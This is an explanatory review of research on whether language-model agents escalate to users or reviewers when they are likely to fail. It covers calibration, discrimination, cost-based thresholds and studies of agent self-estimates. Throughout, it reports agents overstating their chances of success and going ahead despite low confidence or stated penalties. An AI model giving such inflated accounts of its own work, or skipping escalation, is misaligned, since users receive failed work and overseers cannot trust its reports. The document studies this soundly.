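# Whether language-model agents escalate when they are likely to fail

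## Failure, confidence and the choice to escalate

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task through tools. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web or changes records in a database, and uses each result to choose its next step. At most points it can either continue or escalate, which means asking the user a question, abstaining, or handing the task to a person or a stronger system. Escalating takes somebody's time, so it is most useful on tasks the agent would otherwise get wrong. Researchers have begun to measure whether agents escalate on those tasks or on others.

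*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a coding agent had to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, an open-source web browser. Before a patch existed, an agent that could study the task and the code, but not run or change anything, put the chance of success at 45%. It wrote that the biggest risk was knowing the exact name of the setting in Chromium, the browser code qutebrowser is built on, with no reference to look it up in. Another agent built on the same model later reviewed the finished patch, found the logic sound and put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

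In everyday use an agent in that position either submits the patch or asks the user. Asking seems worth the interruption when the agent estimates a 45% chance of success, while submitting seems sensible at 82%, at least if a wrong patch does little harm. Kaddour and colleagues collected only the estimates and gave the agents no way to ask, but commercial coding agents can ask questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes.

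Agents also have options between submitting and asking. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts their responses to missing information. An agent may ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on with an assumption that it flags, carry on with an assumption that it treats as fact, or leave out the part that depended on the missing information without saying so. Only asking and waiting is escalation in the strict sense, but a flagged assumption still lets the user catch an error later.

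Judging an agent's conduct requires comparing its probability of failure (how often it would fail if it attempted this task many times), its estimate of that probability, and its choice to proceed or escalate. Researchers can get the estimate by asking the model for a number (verbalized confidence) or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers (token-probability confidence).

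### Measuring the probability of failure

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task a fixed but unknown probability of success for a particular agent, where "agent" means the model together with its tools, software and grader. The outcome can vary when the same agent repeats a task, but the probability stays the same. A different agent can have a very different probability. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran two models 32 times each on a command-line task. The small model Qwen3.5-9B never solved it, and the much stronger GLM-5.2 solved it 26 times. Both had estimated their chance of success at 88% beforehand, which was close to GLM-5.2's actual rate of 81% but far too high for Qwen3.5-9B.

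The direct way to measure an agent's probability of success on a task is to run the agent on it repeatedly. If the agent succeeds C times in N attempts, the estimate is C/N, so a single run can only give 0% or 100%. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the true probability of success. For a task that the agent solves half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five runs, 16 with ten and 9 with 32.

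How much this matters depends on how many tasks an agent solves on some attempts but not others. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models ten times per configuration on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. In five attempts it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. On about 37% of the problems, therefore, five attempts would give a mixture of successes and failures, which a single run cannot show. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model's output deterministic, did not remove the variation. Such variation also occurs outside coding. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another, from an identical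 starting state.

Running an agent repeatedly on each task costs money, so many studies use the failure rate of a group of similar tasks instead. This group rate can hide large differences between tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

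A single pass or fail is the least informative evidence about an individual case. The qutebrowser patch failed, but if an agent's 82% estimates are accurate, about 18 in 100 patches given that estimate will still fail, so this failure alone cannot show that 82% was wrong. Single outcomes become informative when combined over many tasks, and most standard measures use them.

### Scoring the estimates

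An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. The usual measure is expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it.

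Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence ranks successes above failures, regardless of the absolute level of confidence. The standard metric is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. With ties counted as half, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

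The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

Two hypothetical agents show how much these measures can differ. Both succeed on half their tasks. The first always estimates a 50% chance of success. The second estimates 90% before each task it solves and 80% before each task it fails.

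| | Always says 50% | Says 90% on successes, 80% on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 50% | 85% |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't help it decide when to ask because they are the same for every task. Whatever escalation threshold the user sets (the estimated chance of success below which the agent escalates), the agent will send back either every task or none. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant prediction can be calibrated without indicating which cases will go wrong.

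The 90/80 agent has a worse Brier score and a large calibration error, since its confidence is 10 points too low on its successes and 80 points too high on its failures. But a user who knows how it scores tasks can set the threshold at 85% and receive exactly the tasks that would have failed. With a threshold of 50%, the same agent never escalates. Someone with a record of its past results could also correct its scores, reading 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%. Such a correction doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, notes that it can change decisions at a fixed threshold. No correction can separate the constant agent's successes from its failures, because it gives every task the same score.

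Both measures can be misleading. The error of 0.45 in the table is calculated with 80% and 90% in separate bins. If they share one wide bin, the error drops to 0.35, because the underconfidence on successes offsets part of the overconfidence on failures.

Luck limits how high an agent's AUROC can be. Suppose the earlier agent, whose tasks each have a 20% or 80% chance of success, states exactly those probabilities. No one could predict better before the attempt. The agent's calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only about 0.75 because it succeeds at some hard tasks and fails at some easy ones. An AUROC of 0.75 might therefore be mediocre or the best possible, and it takes repeated runs to find out which.

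Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved, while discrimination had improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks.

### Lack of ability and lack of information

An agent can fail because the task is beyond its abilities or because it lacks information it needs. Asking the user helps only in the second case.

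Trinh and colleagues separate lack of information from lack of ability by experiment. They took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or obscured several facts in each. One database request, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". With all the facts restored, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. Without the facts or any way to ask for them, success was close to impossible by design, because the benchmark included only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time under those conditions. Almost all of the difference is due to lack of information. The 9% to 14% of database tasks that a model failed even with all the facts, and the 15% to 33% of coding tasks, are closer to lack of ability. For those tasks, the useful forms of escalation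 are abstaining and handing over.

Lin and colleagues observe that an ambiguous request calls for clarification, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for looking something up or deferring to someone else. They add that a single confidence score that combines the two cannot show which response is needed. The qutebrowser agent lacked a fact about Chromium that the user may not have known either, so access to the documentation might have helped more than asking the user.

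### Confidence before, during and after an attempt

What an agent's estimate of its chance of success refers to depends on when the agent makes it. Before the attempt, the estimate covers any attempt the agent might make, so it should be compared with the success rate over repeated runs. Afterwards, it covers one finished piece of work, which is already right or wrong. According to Kaddour and colleagues, an early estimate can help avoid wasted effort on a hopeless task, one made midway can help halt a run that is going badly, and a late one can help identify doubtful work to send to a human reviewer.

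Confidence estimates made during a run are the hardest to score. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) lists three reasons why confidence at a given step might be higher for successes than for failures: the task is easy, this attempt is going well, or the episode is nearly over. He therefore computes AUROC between tasks and, separately, between succeeding and failing attempts at the same task. This precaution matters because in one of his test environments, a simulated household, a predictor given only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.787, while a Qwen2.5-7B agent trained to state its confidence reached 0.681. An agent can decide whether to ask for help at the outset if it knows which tasks tend to fail, but to decide whether to abandon an attempt and try again, it needs to know whether the next attempt would be better.

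Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give the wrong estimate for the whole task, because it ignores how errors at different steps are correlated. Lin and colleagues show this with an example in which one coin toss decides both steps of a task. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is calibrated, and the product is 25%. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never succeeds if one needs heads and the other tails.

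### Origins

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an uncertain case, and the relation between the system's errors and its rejections. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, restate the rule. They assign one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a rejection, and the system abstains whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting. An agent's threshold for escalating follows similar reasoning, with more kinds of penalty.

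Later work on this "reject option" distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that a system that rejects cases based on a confidence score depends heavily on the quality of that score, which applies directly to agents. Chow's classifier could not ask for the missing information and then continue.

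*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for language models. The researchers, working at Anthropic, studied two probabilities in models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already proposed is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives, before proposing an answer, that it will answer a question correctly. As the ground truth for P(IK), they used the fraction of repeated answers that were correct. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A model trained to predict P(IK) on trivia could partly do so on mathematics and code, but it was poorly calibrated there. These are old models giving short answers, so the results provide little evidence about a current agent on a long task. Kaddour and colleagues adapted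 the idea as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed" at a task that takes many steps.

Kadavath and colleagues also raised a doubt that is still unresolved: a model might learn how hard a question is in general without learning anything about its own abilities. They compared two models of similar ability and found each somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge. The distinction between general difficulty and a model's own ability can matter a lot for escalation. "Most capable agents would manage this" was a fair judgment of a command-line task that GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32 attempts, but it was useless for predicting whether Qwen3.5-9B would succeed.

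### Two links that can break

Psychologists divide the ability to manage one's own thinking into monitoring (judging how well one is doing) and control (acting on that judgment). Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply this division to language models in *Metacognition in LLMs*, and it fits escalation well. Monitoring links the agent's actual probability of failure to its estimate of that probability, and control links the estimate to its choice of whether to escalate.

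An agent that is likely to fail may not escalate because its estimate is wrong or because it doesn't act on its estimate. Qwen3.5-9B put its chance of success at 88% on a task it never solved, so an agent with that estimate would have gone ahead and failed even if it followed the rule "ask below 50%". In the second case, an agent might put its chances at 45%, have a user who would gladly answer a question, and submit anyway. A study that records only choices and outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases, which need different fixes. Better estimates won't help an agent that ignores them, while a stricter threshold does nothing useful if the agent is as confident when it fails as when it succeeds.

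## The cost rule for when an agent should escalate

Whether an agent should proceed at a given level of confidence depends on what an error would cost and what a question would cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply Chow's kind of reasoning to language models with two costs. Escalating always costs c_l, the labour of the person who takes over. Proceeding costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, where c_w is larger than c_l. If the agent is right with probability p, proceeding costs (1 − p)c_w on average, so escalating is cheaper when

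c_l < (1 − p)c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 50% if an error costs twice as much as a question, 75% if it costs four times as much, and 99% if it costs a hundred times as much. In the qutebrowser example, the early estimate of 45% justifies a question if a wrong patch costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a question. The later estimate of 82% justifies a question only if a wrong patch costs more than about 5.6 times as much.

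Suppose an error costs 4 and a question costs 1. An agent that is right 60% of the time, but believes it is right 80% of the time, calculates an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for proceeding. That is less than the cost of asking, so it proceeds. The true expected cost is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The agent applied the rule correctly but loses an average of 0.6 per task compared with asking.

Researchers who score question-answering often write the rule in points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts λ for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, so it beats abstaining when p > λ/(1 + λ). Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. Setting c_l = 1 and c_w = 1 + λ in the threshold 1 − c_l/c_w gives the same result, λ/(1 + λ). If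 an error is four times as bad as a question, the penalty λ is therefore 3, not 4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a penalty of t/(1 − t) in the test's instructions to make a model answer only when its confidence is above t.

### The cost of a constant bias

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if an agent misjudges its chances by the same amount on every task, the effect is the same as shifting its threshold. Let p be the true chance of success, μ the bias and τ* the best threshold. The agent escalates when p + μ < τ*, just as an unbiased agent with a threshold of τ* − μ would. The agent in the example overestimates its chances by 20 points, so its threshold of 75% is in effect 55%, and it attempts tasks with a true chance of success between 55% and 75% that it should escalate. An underconfident agent escalates some tasks that it should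 attempt.

In the proof, the threshold increases slightly from some value τ. The agent then escalates tasks at τ instead of proceeding with them, which changes the expected cost of each by c_l − (1 − τ)c_w. This change is negative when τ is below τ* and positive when it is above, so the expected cost grows as the effective threshold moves away from τ* in either direction.

The increase in cost depends on how many tasks have a true chance of success near the threshold. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the extra cost per task is c_wμ²/2, as long as the effective threshold stays between 0 and 1. In the example, a bias of 10 points adds 0.02 to a minimum cost of 0.875 per task, and a bias of 20 points adds 0.08. If no task has a true chance between 55% and 75%, the 20-point bias adds no cost.

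A constant bias is also easy to correct, since a user who knows about the 20 points can raise the threshold to 95%. Real biases are less regular. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The average estimate, 80%, was close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the estimates were up to 38 points too low for some loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments, so no single change to the threshold corrects both errors.

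### Conditions for the rule to work

The argument for escalating based on confidence assumes that the agent's estimates are calibrated, that they distinguish successes from failures, that someone knows the costs, that the agent acts on its estimates, and that the person it asks would do better than the agent.

Calibration lets a user take the estimates at face value. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates an older result: predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone, whatever their costs, would have done better by consistently responding to some prediction with a different action. But calibration across all tasks doesn't guarantee calibration on one user's tasks, as *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of success on every task, and succeeds on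 all its coding tasks and 60% of its database tasks. If there are equal numbers of each, the agent is perfectly calibrated overall. But a user who has only database tasks and relies on the estimates has an average cost of 1.6 per task instead of 1.

If the costs never change, the rule doesn't require calibrated estimates. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that an estimate only needs to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. For the earlier agent that states 90% before its successes and 80% before its failures, raising the threshold from 75% to 85% cuts the average cost from 2 to 0.5, although its estimates stay miscalibrated.

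Calibration is of little use without discrimination. At a threshold of 75%, the earlier agent that always reports 50% confidence escalates everything and costs 1 per task, so the user gains nothing from having it. Real confidence signals can be nearly as uninformative. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence on medical exam questions by the agreement among 20 generated answers. Accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 matched, when it was 79% for Qwen3-4B and 68% for Qwen3-0.6B. At a threshold of 75%, the smaller model should escalate even the questions on which all 20 answers agree.

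Better discrimination doesn't necessarily lower the cost, however. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a conventional classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assumed a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. A second model, trained to predict the classifier's errors, separated them from correct predictions slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). Yet escalating on its estimates cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day, against 0.416 for the confidence rule. When a miss costs 100 reviews, a "cool" prediction is worth reviewing once the risk of error passes 1%, and the second model had only 1,195 examples from which to learn to estimate such small risks. The cost depends on estimates near that threshold,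 whereas AUROC measures ranking over the whole range. This result comes from one task, and the second model beat the confidence rule on six of 12 off-the-shelf classifiers.

The river example also needs more than one threshold. "Cool" predictions should be reviewed above a 1% risk of error and "warm" predictions above 33%, because the two mistakes have different costs. An agent also needs different thresholds if a wrong search wastes a minute and a wrong deletion loses a customer's records. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume known, fixed costs and acknowledge that real ones may be uncertain or vary with context. A user who thinks an error costs as much as ten questions, when it costs as much as four, will set the threshold at 90%. The agent then asks about tasks it would get right 85% of the time, at a cost of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6. Its choices alone can't distinguish it from an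 agent that has the right costs but underestimates its accuracy by 15 points.

An agent may also estimate its chances well and be told the costs, yet use neither when deciding whether to escalate. Wang and colleagues found that raising the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often models abstained. At a penalty of 100, an agent should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. An agent that knows it is right 90% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question by answering. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that when models are given no costs, the confidence thresholds implied by their choices differ widely from model to model.

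### When the person asked can be wrong

The rule so far assumes that escalating always leads to the right result. If the reviewer errs with probability h, and that error costs as much as the agent's, escalating costs c_l + hc_w and the threshold falls by h, to 1 − h − c_l/c_w. If a question costs 1 and an error costs 4, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%. The agent that is right 60% of the time should still ask, because escalating costs 1.4 and proceeding costs 1.6. If the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, escalating costs 1.8, so the overconfident agent would be right to proceed, though only by luck.

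According to Yu and colleagues, review makes the final decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on escalated cases. In the river data, this break-even point was about 93% accuracy. A less accurate reviewer could still reduce the cost by catching high-cost misses.

Using a single value of h also assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on every case, but people may struggle with the same cases as the agent. In the general rule that Lin and colleagues describe from research on "learning to defer", the model hands over a case when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. This rule may not select the most uncertain cases. If an agent fails a task 70% of the time and the expert fails it 60% of the time, handing it over prevents a loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the cost of asking. If the agent fails 40%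 of the time and the expert 5%, handing the task over prevents a loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4.

Asking an expert for information can help an agent even when handing over the case doesn't. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a machine and an expert have different evidence and each is right half the time. However the cases are divided between them, accuracy stays at one half, but giving the machine the expert's evidence raises it.

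Intervening can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, their system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let p now be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of the successful runs that it ruins. Intervention changes the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

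On questions that required several steps of research, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time alone and at most 38.5% with interventions. Interventions did help Qwen-3-8B, which failed about 89% of a pilot set of simulated household tasks. In the pilot, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. In the full test, the best method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Unlike a user's answer, these interventions gave the agent no new facts about the task, so asking the user may not cause the same harm. The study still shows that predicting failure accurately is not enough to make intervention worthwhile.

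### Irreversible steps

On a long task, an agent can often try a step before deciding whether to ask. Suppose it has a 70% chance of getting a step right and will know immediately afterwards whether it did. An error still costs 4 and a question 1. If the agent can undo a wrong step, it should try the step first and ask only if it fails, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If it can't undo the step, trying first has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it should ask first. Once an irreversible step has gone wrong, asking would only add 1 to the loss of 4, even though the simple rule would have the agent escalate because the probability of failure is now 100%.

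More generally, if escalating can prevent only a share s of the cost of failure, the threshold becomes 1 − c_l/(sc_w). In the example, the threshold is 50% when escalating can prevent half the cost, and escalating is never worthwhile when it can prevent a quarter or less. Lin and colleagues conclude that a threshold on risk is optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises with risk. Two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a simple question would save one and nothing would save the other.

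In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of clarification disappears. They removed information from task instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. On one benchmark of tool use, they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, the models solved 40% of tasks without clarification and 80% with full instructions. They solved 78% when clarification came at the 10% point and 50% when it came at the 30% point. At the 70% point, it no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually, but when it came at the 90% point, the models solved only 25% of tasks, compared with 33% without clarification. The samples were small, with at most 28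 combinations of model and task for each kind of information.

One response is to decide before every action whether to escalate. In Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues' *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action and a larger one takes over when the small model's token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty. In a simulated household where wrong actions can ruin an episode, handing over about 15% of decisions matched the larger model's success rate. Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68% of episodes alone, 77% when randomly chosen steps were handed to GPT-5.2, and 81% when handovers were based on uncertainty.

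### Limited review

The rule treats each task separately, as if the person always had time for one more question. Yu and colleagues show that if there is time for only k reviews, the best choice is to review the k cases with the largest expected saving, leaving out any where review would cost more than it saves. Ranking cases by expected saving can give a different order from ranking them by risk.

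In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of reviewing an answer by multiplying its risk of being wrong by how correctable the error is and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors, with a limit of 144 reviews. Whether answers were ranked by risk or by review value, nearly all of the 144 selected were wrong. But about 102 of the wrong answers selected by review value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

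The researchers set the correctability scores themselves, by type of error, and used no human reviewers, so the size of the gain is specific to their test. The review-value ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because those were often the hardest to correct. In the run that the researchers break down, answers that overstated the scope of the evidence never reached a reviewer. An organisation that can withhold a suspicious answer without correcting it might prefer to rank by risk and severity.

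When several agents share one person, a question from one can delay the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that can search for a missing fact, ask for it, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. They prove that no ranking based on a separate score for each agent is always optimal. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

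Saketos and colleagues include waiting time in the threshold. In their main experiments, an error costs four times as much as a review, which alone would give the familiar 75% threshold. But each waiting case adds a cost, and the experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds. With no cases waiting, their formula gives a threshold of at most 69%, and the threshold falls as the queue grows.

Their system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback only on answers that an expert reviews. If it overestimates the accuracy at some level, it stops sending those answers for review and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore start with pessimistic estimates, so the system sends more cases to the experts at first.

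## How well agents estimate their own chance of success

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt the same 100 tasks, including the qutebrowser task. The tasks were a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, whose software problems usually require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model, the assessor, estimated the chance of success without running or changing any code. Depending on the stage, it saw the task and the original code, a record of the attempt so far, or the finished patch. The table shows its average estimates.

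| | Before the attempt | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Finished patch | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

If the estimates were calibrated, their average would be close to the success rate. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is 4 to 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gaps of 34 to 55 points between the two on the finished patches.

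The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all three models and every kind of estimate, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. An agent that escalated only when its estimate was below 70% would have gone ahead with well over half of the tasks it failed. Asking a different model would not have helped much either. Before the attempt, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

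The estimates ranked successes above failures only weakly, which limits how well a user could correct for overconfidence. Before the attempt, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 for Claude (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini, whose estimates were nearly all close to 100%. With the finished patch in view, it was 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51, respectively. The intervals are wide because each model solved few tasks, and Gemini solved only 22. GPT-5.2-Codex's early estimates could be anything from guesswork (0.50) to a moderately useful signal (0.75).

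In all three models, the assessor ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, when it had more information. None of the differences is statistically significant, and the three comparisons are not independent because the models attempted the same 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. The qutebrowser reviewer fits this explanation, since it was reassured by logic that looked sound. So does a reviewer that estimated an 85% chance of success for a one-line fix to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The fix requested an extra field from the search index, but another function left that field out of the response. A reviewer instructed to look for bugs found the omission and estimated a 25% chance.

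### Falling confidence during a run

Confidence fell steadily during a run, decreasing in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's, a pattern that Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The decline did little to distinguish failing runs from successful ones, because average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

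Growing doubt improved calibration because the estimates were far too high at first. Claude's expected calibration error fell from 0.31 at the first checkpoint to 0.21 at the last. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so a monitor that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successes and failures at similar rates. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.53. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, which may be a real exception, but 22 successes are too few to be sure.

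Claude's average estimate then jumped from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch. On a fixed set of tasks, the average of calibrated estimates must equal the success rate at every stage, because new evidence raises some estimates and lowers others by amounts that balance out. A large swing in the average therefore shows that the estimates are wrong at some stage. The jump probably happened because the assessor saw dead ends and incomplete code in the records of unfinished runs, but neither in the finished patches, whether or not they worked.

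### Rising confidence in the agent doing the work

In the first experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models the 1,140 short Python problems in BigCodeBench. A model read each problem and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in one attempt. In a separate conversation, it tried to solve the problem. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have worked out the solution before giving its estimate.

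The instructions warned that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences. All the Llama, GPT and Claude models still overestimated their success rates, though most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank problems better, but most Claude models ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models did. The more capable Llama and GPT models were not clearly better in either respect.

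In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, it estimated its chance of fixing the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

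Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose, because their confidence increased quickly on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence gradually increased on tasks they would fail too. During a run, a Sonnet model's confidence was therefore most useful a few steps in, after it had looked at the code but before it became confident about nearly everything. Several Sonnet models also ranked their results better when they reflected on the submitted work.

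The OpenAI models mostly improved at ranking as they went along, except GPT-5.1 with reasoning on. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, the final AUROC was significantly higher than the first. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to outperform the others, but they did about the same or worse.

### Why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other

The contrast is sharpest for Claude models. Estimates for Opus 4.5's runs dropped 41 points between the first checkpoint and the last, while the Sonnet models' estimates of their own success rose. Easy tasks finishing early can't explain either trend, because both averages cover the same tasks throughout. Kaddour and colleagues placed their checkpoints at fixed fractions of each run, and Barkan and colleagues carried forward the last estimate of any agent that had finished.

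Claude's confidence on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark, fell at least as far in successful runs as in failed ones. A struggling agent should lose confidence, but if difficulty were the whole explanation, confidence should have held up in the successful runs. It is possible, though, that a hard task looks unpromising until shortly before the agent solves it.

The two studies also have no models in common. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude and OpenAI models behaved differently under identical instructions. The choice of model could therefore account for some or all of the contrast, since Opus 4.5 may not behave like the Sonnet models.

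The wording of the question is another possible explanation. Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which invites criticism. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, and asked for a likelihood without suggesting what to look for. The instruction to look for bugs lowered the average estimate for finished patches by 13 to 15 points, so wording can have a sizeable effect. But the assessor had the same instructions at every checkpoint, so wording alone doesn't explain a steady fall. It would have to combine with something that changed during the run, such as a growing list of mistakes to criticise.

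The remaining explanation is that an agent judges its own work differently from a newcomer reading the record. An agent that has just decided on a fix has already accepted the reasoning behind it, and it may also tend to stay consistent with its earlier estimates. An experiment by Lin and colleagues provides some support for this explanation. Agents in a simulated household stated their chance of finishing the task at every step, for up to 50 steps. Llama-3.1-8B's average estimate was roughly 60% over the first ten steps and at least 83% over the last ten. But the second figure covers only runs that were still going, so it doesn't prove that confidence rose within each run.

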